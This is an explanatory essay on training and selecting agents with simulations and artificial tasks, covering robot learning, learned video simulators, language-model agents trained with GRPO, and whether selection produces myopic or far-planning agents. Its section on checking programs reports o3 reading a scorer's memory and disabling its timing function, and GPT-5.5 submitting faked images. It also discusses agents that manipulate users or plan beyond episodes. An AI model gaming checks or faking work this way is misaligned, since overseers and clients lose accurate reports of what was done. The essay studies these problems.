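Many robotics researchers now combine simulation with a small amount of data from the real robot. Shi and colleagues did this in February 2026 with *vision-language-action models*, large neural networks that take camera images and a written instruction and output a robot's movements. They used four tabletop tasks: putting an object in a bowl, pushing the cube named in the instruction, and opening and closing a drawer. Training had two stages:

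1. The model learned to imitate a mixture of 20 to 50 demonstrations per task, in which a person operated the real robot, and 1,000 simulated ones.
2. It then practised in the simulator by reinforcement learning. To stop it from forgetting how to control the real robot, each update also penalised it for departing from the real demonstrations.

The table gives success rates on the real robot for π₀.₅, one of the two models tested. The last three columns are all for the task of putting an object in a bowl.

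| Training | Average of four tasks | Familiar conditions | New kinds of object | New starting positions of the arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating real demonstrations only | 26.7% | 71.9% | 25.0% | 40.0% |
| Imitating real and simulated demonstrations | 45.9% | 68.8% | 31.3% | 55.0% |
| Both stages | 66.2% | 81.3% | 56.3% | 70.0% |

Practice in the simulator helped most with new objects. The test of new starting positions covered only 20 combinations of four objects and five arm positions, so the 15-point lead over the second method is a difference of three combinations.

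Other results from the same study are more relevant to choosing an agent. When Shi and colleagues left the real demonstrations out of the second stage, success on the real robot fell from 81 to 40 percent, while success in the simulator kept rising. A firm that watched only the simulated score would have thought the model was improving. Simulated scores were a more useful guide when the real demonstrations were included, because versions that did better in the simulator generally did better on the robot too. Without real demonstrations in either stage, the model succeeded only 6 percent of the time. That rate would probably have been higher with a more realistic simulator, since Shi and colleagues did not try to match materials or lighting.

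Real demonstrations require someone who can already do the target task, at least by remote control. If someone can, the method saves them a lot of time. On the task of opening a drawer, 20 demonstrations with both stages gave results at least as good as 200 demonstrations with either form of imitation alone. But on a task that needs precision, the method didn't make up for the simulator's limits. The robot succeeded in inserting a peg into a hole 2.5 mm wider than the peg 42.5 percent of the time, compared with 32.5 percent for imitation of real and simulated demonstrations.

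### Simulators learned from video

Building a physics simulator for every kitchen or warehouse is slow, so researchers have begun to train simulators on recordings. A video model receives the current camera images and the movements the robot is about to make, and generates the images that should follow. The policy uses these images to choose its next movements, and this repeats until the trial ends. A person or a language model then judges from the video whether the robot succeeded. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* distinguishes these *action-conditioned* models from passive ones, which learn only how scenes tend to continue. Passive models can't be used to compare policies because their predictions don't depend on what the robot does.

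Choromanski and colleagues at Google DeepMind built such a simulator from the company's Veo 2 video model and checked it with more than 1,600 trials on real two-armed robots. It ranked eight versions of a policy accurately on tasks similar to its training data, although its predicted success rates were too low. It also predicted that extra toys on the table would cause the best policy the least trouble, a new background more, and an unfamiliar object the most. Trials in real copies of the altered scenes confirmed this order. With unfamiliar objects, every policy did so badly that it was hard to rank them.

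*RoboWorld* (Jeon, Ye and colleagues, 2026) compared a learned simulator with a public leaderboard based on real trials. Across eight policies, the correlation between simulated and real results was 0.989 for scores and 0.970 for rankings. Both are high, but the rank correlation alone doesn't show whether the simulator picked the best policy, because swapping the best two policies and ranking the other six perfectly would give 0.976.

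The scoring method also affected the ranking. Objects sometimes vanish from generated videos, and a judge that records only success or failure then counts this as a failure by the policy. Jeon and colleagues had a language model give partial credit for progress made before the video went wrong. With success-or-failure scoring, the correlation between the rankings dropped to 0.922.

The 4,186 simulated trials took 100 hours on one Nvidia H100 processor, or about 1.4 minutes each. That is much cheaper than running real robots, but at the same rate the evolutionary search of 1.6 million runs would take about 38,000 processor-hours. Learned simulators are currently better suited to comparing a few finished policies than to running a large search.

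Many learned simulators also overestimate how often policies succeed. *GroundedDream* (2026) found this in two simulators, especially for weaker policies. It suggests that simulators trained mainly on successful demonstrations still predict success when a policy does something different. In *DreamTrue* (2026), some learned simulators showed robots completing tasks after failing to grasp the object.

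A simulator that turns the same share of every policy's failures into successes makes the policies look more alike. Suppose two policies succeed in 40 and 60 percent of real trials, and the simulator turns half of all failures into successes. Their simulated success rates are then 70 and 80 percent. The order is still right, but the difference is twice its standard error only after about 150 trials of each policy, compared with about 50 at the real rates. Developers can run more simulated trials to make up for this.

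More trials don't help if the simulator ranks policies in the wrong order. In *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026), some learned simulators ranked a policy called Octo above another called OpenVLA when they used only two refinement steps to generate images, although OpenVLA does better on real robots. Using fewer steps saves computation, so developers running a large search would be tempted to do it.

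Ma and colleagues compared seven video models using more than 324,000 simulated clips, and found that a simulator's quality depended most on whether the video kept following the robot's actions over a long trial. Realistic images are not a reliable sign of a good simulator. *BWM* (2026) reports widely varying correlations, from 0.483 to 0.986, for six learned simulators on the same five policies. However, *BWM* compares them with a physics simulator, as do *GroundedDream* and *DreamTrue*. A learned simulator could agree perfectly with a physics simulator and reproduce all its errors about friction.

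Even the comparisons with real robots used policies that nobody had selected for high scores in the learned simulator, so they don't show how well it would rank the best policies found by a search. Choromanski and colleagues show one video in which a new object suddenly appears while the gripper is touching something else. A search might well favour policies that trigger such events, much as Sims's search favoured creatures that twitched. Choromanski and colleagues' trials also lasted only eight seconds, and Jeon and colleagues say that long tasks with sustained contact remain difficult to simulate.

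Learned simulators may be more dependable for finding dangerous behaviour than for choosing the best policy. Choromanski and colleagues tested their best policy in generated scenes that contained hazards. The simulated robot touched a person's hand when told to grab a red block quickly, and it closed a laptop with scissors still on the keyboard when told to close it. The real robot did the same when they recreated the scenes with props. A firm can confirm a failure like this with one real trial and reject the policy, but a safe result in simulation doesn't show that the policy will be safe on the real robot.

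## Language-model agents trained on artificial tasks

Agents built from language models mostly work through software, by reading text, calling programs and editing files. Developers can therefore build practice tasks that behave much like the real thing, and this has become common. An imitation online shop can run on the same kind of database as a real one, whereas a robot simulator can only approximate friction. Yu, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *CrossEnv*, compare their own system for producing practice environments and tasks with eleven others, ten of which date from 2025 or 2026. They note that training on real services is difficult because access is restricted and each interaction is expensive. The artificial versions include shops, travel services, databases and code repositories. The target task is whatever real users will later ask the agent to do.

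### One task from start to finish

Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Rufus-Air*, describe in unusual detail how a team at Amazon trained such an agent. They started from the public base version of GLM-4.5-Air, a language model with 106 billion parameters, and trained it in eight stages. In one stage it practised using tools in artificial environments, drawn from a public collection of 1,000. One of these imitates a music-streaming service, and a task there goes roughly like this:

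1. The program loads the service's database and gives the agent a request, which is to make a playlist of an artist's most popular tracks.
2. The agent receives descriptions of its tools, about 35 in a typical environment. Each is a small program that reads or changes the database. One of them creates a playlist that belongs to the current user.
3. The agent writes a tool call, reads the result and writes the next call. It might look up the artist, list the tracks by popularity, create the playlist and add the tracks.
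4. When the agent stops, a checking program written for this task inspects the database. The reward is 1 if the database meets the task's success criteria and 0 if it doesn't. A nearly finished playlist earns nothing.
5. The agent attempts the same task several times from the same starting state. The training method then makes the text and tool calls in its successful attempts more likely.

The method in the last step is called GRPO. Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, give the formula. If attempt *i* earns reward *R*ᵢ, its *advantage* is

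*A*ᵢ = (*R*ᵢ − mean of *R*) / (standard deviation of *R*),

where the mean and standard deviation cover all the attempts at that task. If two of eight attempts succeed, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each success has an advantage of 1.73 and each failure −0.58. The update raises the probability of what the agent wrote in the two successes and lowers the probability of what it wrote in the six failures. GRPO also limits how much the model gains from changing any one probability. With a limit of 20 percent, an action that had a probability of 0.10 earns nothing more from these attempts once its probability reaches 0.12.

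Every action in an attempt gets the same advantage, so a pointless search in a successful attempt becomes more likely along with the useful actions. Like the Pittsburgh style, GRPO needs many complete runs, which are possible here because the program restores the database after each attempt. The agent made 3,072 attempts in each step of this training stage, and the team kept the version from step 68, after about 209,000 attempts.

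The model learns from differences between attempts, so it learns nothing from a task when all its attempts succeed or all fail. Chang and colleagues therefore dropped tasks that the agent already solved reliably or never solved. They also dropped any task that neither the agent nor a stronger model ever passed, since it might have no solution. About 2,000 of the 10,000 tasks remained. These filters can't detect a checking program that is too lenient, because it makes the task easy to pass.

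### What pretraining contributes

The selection process in Ofer's 2019 proposal had to produce a capable agent, whereas here the agent is capable before it sees its first artificial task. Its developers *pretrained* it to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of writing, which includes descriptions of shops, refunds and playlists. The Amazon team then trained it to imitate 9 million examples of conversation, mathematics, programming and tool use. The process also adjusts a single model by gradients, the alternative that Demski thought was hardly different from evolution.

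Chang and colleagues conclude that their reinforcement stages refined abilities rather than building them from scratch. Their results on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, fit this. Before the stage that trained the model on programming problems, it solved 68.6 percent of the test's problems in a single attempt, and 85.1 percent at least once in eight attempts. Afterwards the figures were 75.9 and 87.4 percent. Since the single-attempt figure rose by 7.3 points and the other by only 2.3, the model seems mainly to have become more reliable at problems it could already solve occasionally. (The team kept the version that scored highest on this same test, so the winner's curse probably inflates both gains a little.)

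Reinforcement learning has trouble teaching a model an ability it lacks entirely. Liu and colleagues tried to train Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model from Meta, in a simulated science laboratory where it almost never succeeded. Its success rate was still near zero after extensive training because there were almost no successes to reinforce. They had to show it expert demonstrations first.

Pretraining makes the third premise easier to satisfy, since the proxy tasks don't have to teach an agent everything about the target. It also makes the evidence harder to interpret, because an agent that serves real customers well may have learned how mostly from pretraining text rather than from the simulated shop. Comparing the same model before and after training on the proxy tasks shows how much that training helped.

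### Gains on other tasks

Chang and colleagues made this comparison for the tool-use stage. The success rate rose from 35.0 to 42.8 percent on MCP-Atlas, a test of multi-step tool use, and from 74.0 to 83.8 percent on Tau2-Retail, in which the agent handles requests from a shop's customers. Scores in mathematics, science, programming and following instructions held steady or rose slightly.

Neither test was part of the artificial environments, so the skills carried over. But a language model plays the customers in Tau2-Retail, so that gain is a transfer from one simulation to another. The model was probably also familiar with this kind of task, since the examples it had imitated earlier included a public dataset, AReaL-tau2-data. The 9.8-point gain came after that training, so the training can't explain it, but it may have made the gain easier to achieve.

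A later stage, which trained the agent to work on software in a command line, had a less lasting effect. It raised the score on SWE-bench Verified, a test based on real software repairs, from 65.6 to 67.8 percent. After two more stages of training on other tasks, the score was back at 65.6 percent.

Yu and colleagues at Alibaba and two Beijing universities asked more directly how far such training carries over. Their artificial tasks involve several services at once. An agent might have to book a flight and a hotel, then reserve a restaurant that suits the arrival time and the hotel's location. To build a task, their system:

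- finds services that deal with the same kinds of thing, such as people or cities, and combines some of their tools into a plausible job;
- makes the databases consistent, so that a hotel has the same address in the booking service and on the map;
- carries out the job once and derives the checking rules from its goals and the results;
- keeps the task only if a replay passes every rule and at least two of five independent attempts by an agent succeed.

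Three small Qwen3 models were trained first on 800 demonstrations and then with reinforcement learning on 2,154 tasks of increasing complexity. One experiment used familiar services in combinations that had not appeared in training. The table gives the gain in success rate over the untrained model, in percentage points.

| Model size | Combinations seen in training | New combinations |
|---|---|---|
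| 1.7 billion parameters | 6.7 | 5.3 |
| 4 billion | 30.0 | 24.0 |
| 8 billion | 28.0 | 16.0 |

The two smaller models kept about four fifths of their gain on new combinations of services, while the largest kept 57 percent. Each service was already familiar, so the combinations were only mildly new, like new levels of a known game.

In another experiment, the training tasks needed at most 14 tool calls, and the test tasks needed 16 to 18 or 24 to 28. The two larger models improved on both groups of test tasks during training, but the smallest got worse on the longer tasks late in training. Yu and colleagues measured the share of checks passed, which can be much higher than the share of tasks completed. If a task has 26 checks and an agent passes each one independently with probability 0.95, it completes the whole task only 26 percent of the time.

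They also tested the models on four outside benchmarks and grouped the tasks by how closely their instructions resembled those in training. Even on the least similar tasks, the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models scored higher on average than the same models without this training, and gains were not consistently larger on more similar tasks. The models may have learned general skills. But tasks with differently worded instructions can require the same skill, so this measure may not capture how similar the required skills are.

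Combining several services in one task seems to have helped. Yu and colleagues gave the 8-billion model the same demonstrations and then trained it either on tasks with one service or on tasks with several:

| Outside benchmark | Untrained | Demonstrations only | One service per task | Several services per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service (τ²-bench) | 11.5% | 8.5% | 8.8% | 11.5% |
| Planning purchases (DeepPlanning) | 1.7% | 3.3% | 6.7% | 7.5% |
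| General assistance (Claw-Eval) | 14.4% | 16.9% | 15.4% | 20.0% |

The demonstrations made the model worse at customer service, and practice with several services only returned it to its starting level. The full programme raised its scores on the three benchmarks to 12.3, 10.8 and 23.6 percent. Qwen3.8-Max, a far larger general model, scored 70 percent on planning purchases. Yu and colleagues warn that artificial services leave out changing interfaces, unreliable responses and complicated business rules, and that their results don't show that the model performs reliably on entirely new services.

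### Losses on other tasks

Training on proxy tasks can also damage abilities that the model already had. Liu and colleagues, mostly at Meta, showed this in January 2026 with four environments that the agent reads and acts in as text:

- WebShop, an imitation online shop where the agent has to find a product that matches a request
- Sokoban, the box-pushing puzzle
- ALFWorld, a simulated household with instructions such as slicing an apple
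- SciWorld, the simulated laboratory in which the untrained model had failed

They trained the Llama model on one environment at a time and tested it on all four. The table gives success rates for the version that was first trained to imitate demonstrations, averaged over three training runs. Bold figures are for the environment used in training.

| Trained on | ALFWorld | WebShop | Sokoban | SciWorld |
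|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of them (starting point) | 21.9% | 38.3% | 14.1% | 18.0% |
| ALFWorld | **82.5%** | 30.5% | 9.8% | 10.0% |
| WebShop | 17.0% | **67.0%** | 9.0% | 13.8% |
| Sokoban | 20.0% | 34.0% | **49.8%** | 13.0% |
| SciWorld | 19.8% | 35.8% | 12.0% | **38.2%** |

Success in the training environment rose by 36 points on average, while all twelve scores in the other environments fell, by about 4 points on average. Training on ALFWorld produced the largest gain (60.6 points), so a developer who watched only the training scores would have ranked it first, but it also lowered scores in the other environments the most. It hurt performance in SciWorld more than training on box-pushing puzzles did, even though ALFWorld and SciWorld both involve finding and handling objects in rooms.

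Liu and colleagues concluded that two features of an environment limit the damage. The first is how much information the agent has to read at each step. Descriptions averaged 1,572 characters in ALFWorld and 2,851 to 3,114 in the other environments. The second is how much planning a task requires, which they measured by the average number of steps per attempt. This was 33.9 in WebShop and 42.0 to 44.0 in the other environments. SciWorld and Sokoban, the two environments that did the least harm, scored fairly high on both.

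Four environments are too few to establish a pattern, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. Their measure of planning is also doubtful, because they counted every failed attempt as 50 steps. The model failed at about 82 percent of SciWorld tasks, so failures account for roughly 41 of the 43.5 steps it averaged there. The measure therefore reflects how hard the tasks were for this model more than how much planning they needed.

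Liu and colleagues tested whether a model forgets more when it learns more, which could also explain why SciWorld produced both the smallest gain and the least damage. They trained longer on Sokoban and SciWorld. The gain on Sokoban rose to 68.4 points, more than ALFWorld's, but training on Sokoban still did less harm to performance in the other environments than training on ALFWorld or WebShop.

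The researchers also tested the role of information directly by adding irrelevant text to what the agent read in half of its attempts. In ALFWorld, the description might mention that the wall was blue, or that a monitor was showing a shopping page. This resembles domain randomisation in robotics, because the agent must learn what to ignore. It helped most after training on WebShop, when success in ALFWorld rose from 17.0 to 25.8 percent. But the extra text mostly reduced losses. Of the nine scores on other environments for this version of the model, only that one ended above its starting point.

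Earlier imitation also affected what the model forgot. Training on Sokoban cut its success at WebShop by 56 percent if it had not first practised WebShop by imitation, and by 11 percent if it had. However, imitation made the model more likely to lose skills that the demonstrations did not cover. After training on WebShop, success at Sokoban, which wasn't in the demonstrations, fell by 36 percent, while a model without the imitation stage lost nothing. A developer who knows the target task can include something similar in the demonstrations, but one who doesn't risks weakening a skill the target will need.

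Broader training may explain why Rufus-Air avoided such losses in its tool-use stage. That stage drew its tasks from a collection of 1,000 environments and came after training on 9 million varied examples, while Liu and colleagues used one environment at a time. But Rufus-Air was also about 13 times as large, and neither team varied the number of environments while keeping everything else the same.

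### Checking programs that accept wrong solutions

The agent is rewarded for any solution that the checking program accepts. Suppose the task is to write code that sorts a list, and the checker tests the code on three lists. Code that only returns three stored answers would pass without sorting anything.

GRPO can make such a trick common even if the agent rarely tries it at first. Suppose honest attempts at a hard programming task pass 20 percent of the time, the trick passes 90 percent of the time, and the agent uses the trick in one attempt out of 20. The average reward is 0.95 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.235. On average, attempts that use the trick score 0.665 above this, and honest attempts score 0.035 below it. Training therefore favours the trick, even though honest attempts produce about four fifths of the successes.

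In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, reports asking OpenAI's model o3 to make a piece of code run faster. o3 wrote code that searched the scoring program's memory for the right answer, which the scorer had already calculated, and returned it. The code also disabled a function that the scorer needed to measure the time correctly. METR found some kind of cheating in 39 of o3's 128 attempts (30 percent) at RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning engineering tasks, and in 8 of 1,087 attempts (0.7 percent) at a larger set of software tasks. A likely reason for the difference is that o3 could read the scoring code in RE-Bench. METR was testing a finished model, but if the same scores had been used as rewards in training, they would have reinforced the cheating and perhaps affected what the model aims at elsewhere.

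A checker can also distort an agent's behaviour in ways nobody would call cheating. Chang and colleagues trained their model to follow instructions and judged each answer against a list of conditions. When the list had about ten conditions, some of them optional, the model learned to write long, repetitive answers that covered as many as possible. When the list had only necessary conditions, the average answer shrank during training from about 5,400 to 3,600 *tokens*, the short pieces of text that a language model reads and writes.

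Chang and colleagues also ordered the stages of training by how easily an agent could exploit the reward. The stages in which programs check mathematics and code came early, and the stage in which a language model judges open-ended answers came last. This order reduces the time the agent spends training on an unreliable reward, but doesn't make that reward more reliable.

Yu and colleagues tested their checkers on a sample of 100 tasks, and all correct solutions passed. In tests on part of the sample, solutions that left out a required step did not get full marks, while solutions with harmless changes to the order of queries still did. Such tests can catch mistakes that developers anticipate, but they are less likely to reveal a trick like o3's, which an agent finds by making hundreds of thousands of attempts.

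### Artificial tests and paid work

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) introduced a test much closer to the target in *Remote Labor Index*. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, the test consists of 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields, including architecture, video animation and data analysis, worth more than $140,000 in total. The agent gets the client's instructions and files and has to produce the finished work. The score is the share of projects in which human reviewers judge the result at least as good as a professional's.

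Scale Labs, one of the index's creators, reported that the best agent scored 2.5 percent when the index appeared in October 2025. Claude Fable 5 reached 16.1 percent in July 2026. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported a score of 41.3 percent for Fable 5.2. That is 99 of the 240 projects, up from 6 for the best agent a year earlier. Anthropic's table lists Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at about 21 percent.

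This rise doesn't show how much training on artificial tasks helped, because the newer models also differ in their pretraining and size, and their developers don't publish full lists of training tasks. The software around the models changed too. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, describes the July test, in which a second agent inspected the work as a demanding client would and sent it back for changes. Each agent had 24 hours and a powerful graphics processor, and Fable 5 could spend up to $150 per project, while the other models had a limit of $50. To measure the effect of the artificial tasks, a developer would have to test two versions of one model, with and without that training, using the same software and budget. The results do show that agents trained by current methods can do a substantial share of real projects, which they could not do a year earlier.

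Scores on constructed tasks are a poor guide to the level of success on paid work. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* include tasks that experts wrote to resemble work in investment banking, law and consulting. Opus 5.5 scored 73.5 percent on them, more than three times its score on the freelance projects. Some of this gap exists because the freelance projects involve much more design, sound and video.

Models sometimes rank in a different order on different tests. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, notes that Opus 5.5 still beats Fable 5.2 on GDPval-AA and AA-Briefcase, two tests in which a judge rates the finished work. A firm that chose between the two models by those tests would have picked Opus 5.5, which completes about half as many freelance projects as Fable 5.2. A high rank also doesn't guarantee that a model is good enough for a particular employer. Hong (2026), in *How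 good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that six models, including the two that lead Epoch AI's general index of capabilities, all fell short of the standard that Epoch expects of its employees.

Developers could try to close the gap by training agents directly on freelance projects, but they would need a cheap way to grade the work. The Center for AI Safety, the index's other creator, tried replacing its human reviewers with an AI grader that it had calibrated on older models. 新智元 reports that the grader ranked the newer models in roughly the right order but overstated GPT-5.5's score nearly threefold and Opus 4.8's about two and a half times. On one project, GPT-5.5 submitted faked images of a 3D model, which a reviewer could detect only by opening the 3D model and inspecting its shape. Training an agent on scores from a grader that missed this would teach the agent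 to fake its work.

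## Whether agents selected on separate episodes look beyond them

Nearly every search described so far scored its candidates on tasks that end, such as a game level, a robot trial or a request to a simulated shop, but a cooling plant or a live market keeps running. An agent that plans only to the end of an episode might meet each day's temperature target by running the plant's pumps at full power, and wear them out within months. An agent that plans further ahead than its designers expected might mislead other traders today to profit next month. A firm therefore needs to know how far ahead the agent it selects will plan.

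### Demski's argument

In the 2019 exchange, Demski argued that Ofer's scheme would tend to produce short-sighted agents. The argument has five steps:

1. The search scores each task separately and adds up the scores.
2. Nothing a candidate does in one task changes what it meets in another.
3. So a candidate gains nothing by giving up reward in one task to do better in another, and the search has no reason to favour candidates that would.
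4. Learning to act well online takes a great deal of data, so developers will probably cut long scenarios into many short episodes.
5. The winner will then be myopic about anything that takes longer than an episode.

Suppose developers cut ten years of prices into 2,500 one-day episodes, and a trade costs $10 in fees today but earns $30 next week. The trade makes $20 overall, but in a one-day episode it only loses $10, so the search drops candidates that make the trade. With one-month episodes, most such trades would turn a profit within the episode, but the developers would have only 120 episodes. Demski did not claim to be confident that such a procedure would produce short-sighted agents.

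The second step is true by construction for replayed prices and for Atari games that restart each time. The first step depends on which rewards the developers add together. RL² and AdA add up reward over several trials at the same task, so exploring early can increase the total. *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (2026) applies this kind of training to language models. Demski's argument still applies between tasks, but not between trials at the same task.

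The argument rests on how hard it is to tell which action earned which reward. The simplest solution is to credit each result to the policy that was running when it arrived. Demski calls this a myopic assumption, because an earlier policy may have caused the result.

### Weights on later rewards

Demski describes different kinds of myopia with a *generalised objective*. Decision *n* gives each reward *r*ᵢ a weight *f*ₙ(*i*), and the agent chooses the action that maximises

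Σᵢ *f*ₙ(*i*) *r*ᵢ.

The table shows three objectives and two offers. In the second offer, the later reward arrives ten steps from now.

| Objective | Weight *f*ₙ(*i*) | Give up 1 now for 3 at the next step, in the same episode? | Give up 1 now for 10 in the next episode? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute myopia | 1 if *i* = *n*, otherwise 0 | No | No |
| Episodic myopia | 1 if *i* and *n* are in the same episode, otherwise 0 | Yes | No |
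| Exponential discounting | 0.9^(*i*−*n*) for present and later rewards | Yes (worth 2.7) | Yes (worth 3.5) |

Demski suggests calling an objective myopic when decisions made at different times are based on different priorities. Exponential discounting is not myopic by this definition, because the relative value of two future rewards stays the same as they get closer. An agent that divides each reward by one plus the delay in days can reverse its preference. Offered 10 points in ten days or 15 in eleven, it prefers the 15 (1.25 against 0.91). Ten days later, it prefers the 10 (10 against 7.5).

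Myopia is different from having no memory. A program that predicts tomorrow's electricity demand can use ten years of records and still be absolutely myopic, if it aims only to get tomorrow right. A rule that always shuts a power plant down for maintenance in April has no memory, but it gives up output now for later output.

A myopic agent can still do harm. Demski points out that even an absolutely myopic predictor can choose a self-fulfilling prophecy. If enough people believe its forecast that a bank will fail, the bank may fail, and the forecast scores well.

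### The objection that Ofer withdrew

Ofer at first thought that evolution would be less likely than gradient training to produce absolutely myopic agents. Ofer limited this claim to cases where a model's behaviour can affect what it encounters later. Even if correct, the claim would not have applied to two of the proxies Ofer proposed, replayed prices and fresh games of Atari.

The example was a set of models that learn from a stream of questions. In round 1 the right answers are random, so no model can beat chance. But models with a large value of one parameter, θ₈, give answers that make the questions in round 2 easier to predict. Gradient training shouldn't increase θ₈, because θ₈ doesn't improve the answers in round 1, and by round 2 its value no longer matters. Ofer expected evolution to favour a large θ₈, since models with one would do better in round 2 and survive.

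Demski asked why models with a large θ₈ would do better than the others. If the system averages the answers of all its models and they all face the same questions, then an easier round 2 helps models with a small θ₈ just as much, so a large θ₈ does not spread. Ofer agreed and withdrew both the example and the general claim. Ofer explained that the mistake came from applying an argument about a theoretical training algorithm to evolutionary algorithms in general.

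Demski's earlier post *Partial Agency* describes similar free-riding inside one network. Suppose some of the network's connections make one answer slightly worse but make the next question easier. Training weakens those connections because of the worse answer. When the next answer is good, training strengthens every connection that helped produce it, including those that did nothing to make the question easier. Over time, the connections that don't worsen answers outweigh those that do. The manipulation can survive if the same connections happen both to make the next question easier and to help answer it, but *Partial Agency* calls this fragile.

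### Myopic learners in a population

The reply to Ofer assumes that all the models share one stream of questions. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, studied learners that each have their own environment. They asked whether changing only the training method, while keeping the scoring the same, could make a myopic learner start to sacrifice present reward.

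The change they made was to add *population-based training*, which works as follows:

1. Several learners train side by side for a fixed number of steps, called the *interval*.
2. The program compares their scores and replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. It copies both their parameters and their settings, such as the learning rate.
3. It alters the settings at random, and training continues.

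In the first test, a learner predicts two numbers at every step. Both vary randomly around 0, the first with variance σ² and the second with variance 1, so the best guess for each is 0. But if the learner's guess for the second number is above 0.5, the first number will be exactly 0 at the next step. A guess just above 0.5 raises the expected squared error on the second number from 1 to about 1.25, but removes the next step's expected error of σ² on the first. If σ is 1, always guessing 0 for both numbers gives an average total error of 2 per step, while always guessing just above 0.5 for the second gives about 1.25. The designers intended the learner to guess 0.

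The second test is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own past. Its reward depends on what it does now and on what it did at the step before:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting always earns half a point more now and lowers the reward at the next step by a whole point. An agent that always defects gets −1/2 per step, and one that always cooperates gets 0. Krueger and colleagues used a gradient method that gave no weight to future rewards, so the agent was supposed to defect. Cooperation was a sign that training had rewarded the agent for looking ahead.

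Without population-based training, the learners almost always did what their designers intended in both tests, but with it they often gave up present reward for later reward. This happened more in larger populations (the dilemma was run with 10, 100 and 1,000 learners) and with shorter intervals between comparisons. A large population is more likely to contain a learner that happens to cooperate a lot, and frequent comparisons give the program more chances to copy it.

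Longer intervals between comparisons explain part of this. If the program compares learners after ten steps, their rewards include the results of what they did in the first nine. But cooperation also spread when the interval was a single step, and an example in the paper's appendix shows how. Five agents are cooperating, and each earns 0. One switches to defecting and earns 1/2, so the program replaces another agent with a copy of it. At the next step the first defector earns −1/2, because it also defected on the previous step, while the new copy earns 1/2. A step later both earn −1/2, and the program begins to replace them with cooperators. If nothing else changes, all five are cooperating again within six steps of the original switch. Each comparison used only one step of reward, but an agent that cooperates now has probably been cooperating for a while, so it starts from a better position.

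Krueger and colleagues separated these two causes in further experiments. When the outer loop was a gradient method that added up reward over the whole interval, cooperation appeared only with intervals longer than one step. They also tested Q-learning, which keeps an average of the reward that has followed each action, with no population and no weight on the future. In 10 of 30 runs, the agent ended up cooperating most of the time. When such an agent switches to defecting, it earns 1/2 once and then −1/2 repeatedly, which lowers its average for defecting until it switches back. This result required a special starting point, including an invented memory of a bad result from defecting. Without that starting point, the agent always learned to defect.

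These results complicate Demski's point about credit. Crediting today's reward to the policy running today leaves out what earlier policies did. But when the same policy also ran yesterday, its reward today includes the results of its own preparation, so comparing policies by today's reward can favour the one that prepared best.

### Who inherits the benefit

Suppose that 10 of 100 models give up 1 point in each round to make the next round worth 3 points more. If all 100 share one environment, they all get the 3 points, so each sacrifice leaves the ten 1 point behind the others. If each model has its own environment, only the ten get the extra points, so each sacrifice puts them 2 points ahead. Demski's reply to Ofer describes the first case, and Krueger and colleagues' version of population-based training is an example of the second. So Ofer's conclusion is correct for some evolutionary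 methods, though the example given for it was wrong.

A company could run into the second case without noticing. Suppose it tries 20 versions of a coding assistant, gives each its own group of users for two months, and keeps the version with the best results in the final week. A version that spent the first weeks teaching its users to give it easy tasks would have an advantage in the final week.

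A remedy that Krueger and colleagues call *context swapping* moves each learner to the next copy of the environment after every step, so that one learner's investment benefits another. In both small tests, this brought the behaviour close to what it was without population-based training, although cooperation still reached 20 percent with 10 learners and an interval of one step. Context swapping also stopped Q-learning agents from settling into cooperation.

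Context swapping failed in a third experiment, which simulates a news site with ten types of user and ten types of article. A small neural network predicts which article each visitor will click and shows the most likely one at the top. Seeing an article there increases that type of user's interest in similar articles. The more the top article interests users, the more likely they are to return. The network can therefore raise its accuracy by predicting better, or by making its users more predictable and losing those whose clicks it predicts badly.

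Krueger and colleagues trained 20 recommenders, each with its own copy of the same initial users, and compared their accuracy every ten steps. With population-based training, accuracy rose faster, but who used the site and what they liked also changed faster, and the users' interests changed more in total. Typically, after a few hundred steps, nearly all the visitors were of one type. Among recommenders of equal accuracy, those trained with selection had changed their users less than the others when accuracy was below 60 percent, and more when it was above. Better predictions therefore don't fully explain the extra change.

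These simulated users were designed to shift, and the results depended on some of the settings, such as the user base changing faster than individual interests. The experiment shows that selection can strengthen such an effect, but it doesn't show how large the effect would be on a real site.

Under population-based training, swapping the recommenders did not significantly affect how much users changed. There were twice as many recommenders as steps between comparisons, so no recommender returned to its old users in that time. Krueger and colleagues think the method is unsuitable here because the groups of users become more different, so the best recommendations for one group are no longer the best for another. In the two small tests, by contrast, every copy of the environment had the same rules throughout.

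A full reset is more reliable. If every episode starts with new users or the original prices, nothing an agent does in one episode changes the starting conditions of the next. Ofer's examples of past prices and Atari games work this way, and so does XLand, where developers also replaced worse agents with copies of better ones. The risk returns if developers save time by letting a simulated market continue from one episode to the next, or if they train on live users, whom nobody can reset.

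### What a search rewards and what an agent wants

With clean resets, Demski's third step holds, and the search doesn't reward planning across tasks. The fifth step, that the winner will be myopic, needs more support. In the report *Scheming AIs*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith explains why by separating two meanings of "episode" and then asking what the agent itself cares about.

The *intuitive episode* is whatever unit developers find natural, such as one game or one conversation. It can differ from the *incentivised episode*, which is the span over which training penalises a model for failing to plan. Suppose 1,000 agents each play 100 games of StarCraft, and the developers keep the one that does best in the last game. They may consider each game an episode, but an agent that sacrificed the first 99 games to do better in the hundredth would have an advantage. Similarly, a language model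 learns by predicting one piece of text at a time, but its training also rewards calculations that help with later pieces. Carlsmith adds that an outer loop may apply much weaker pressure than the gradient training inside it.

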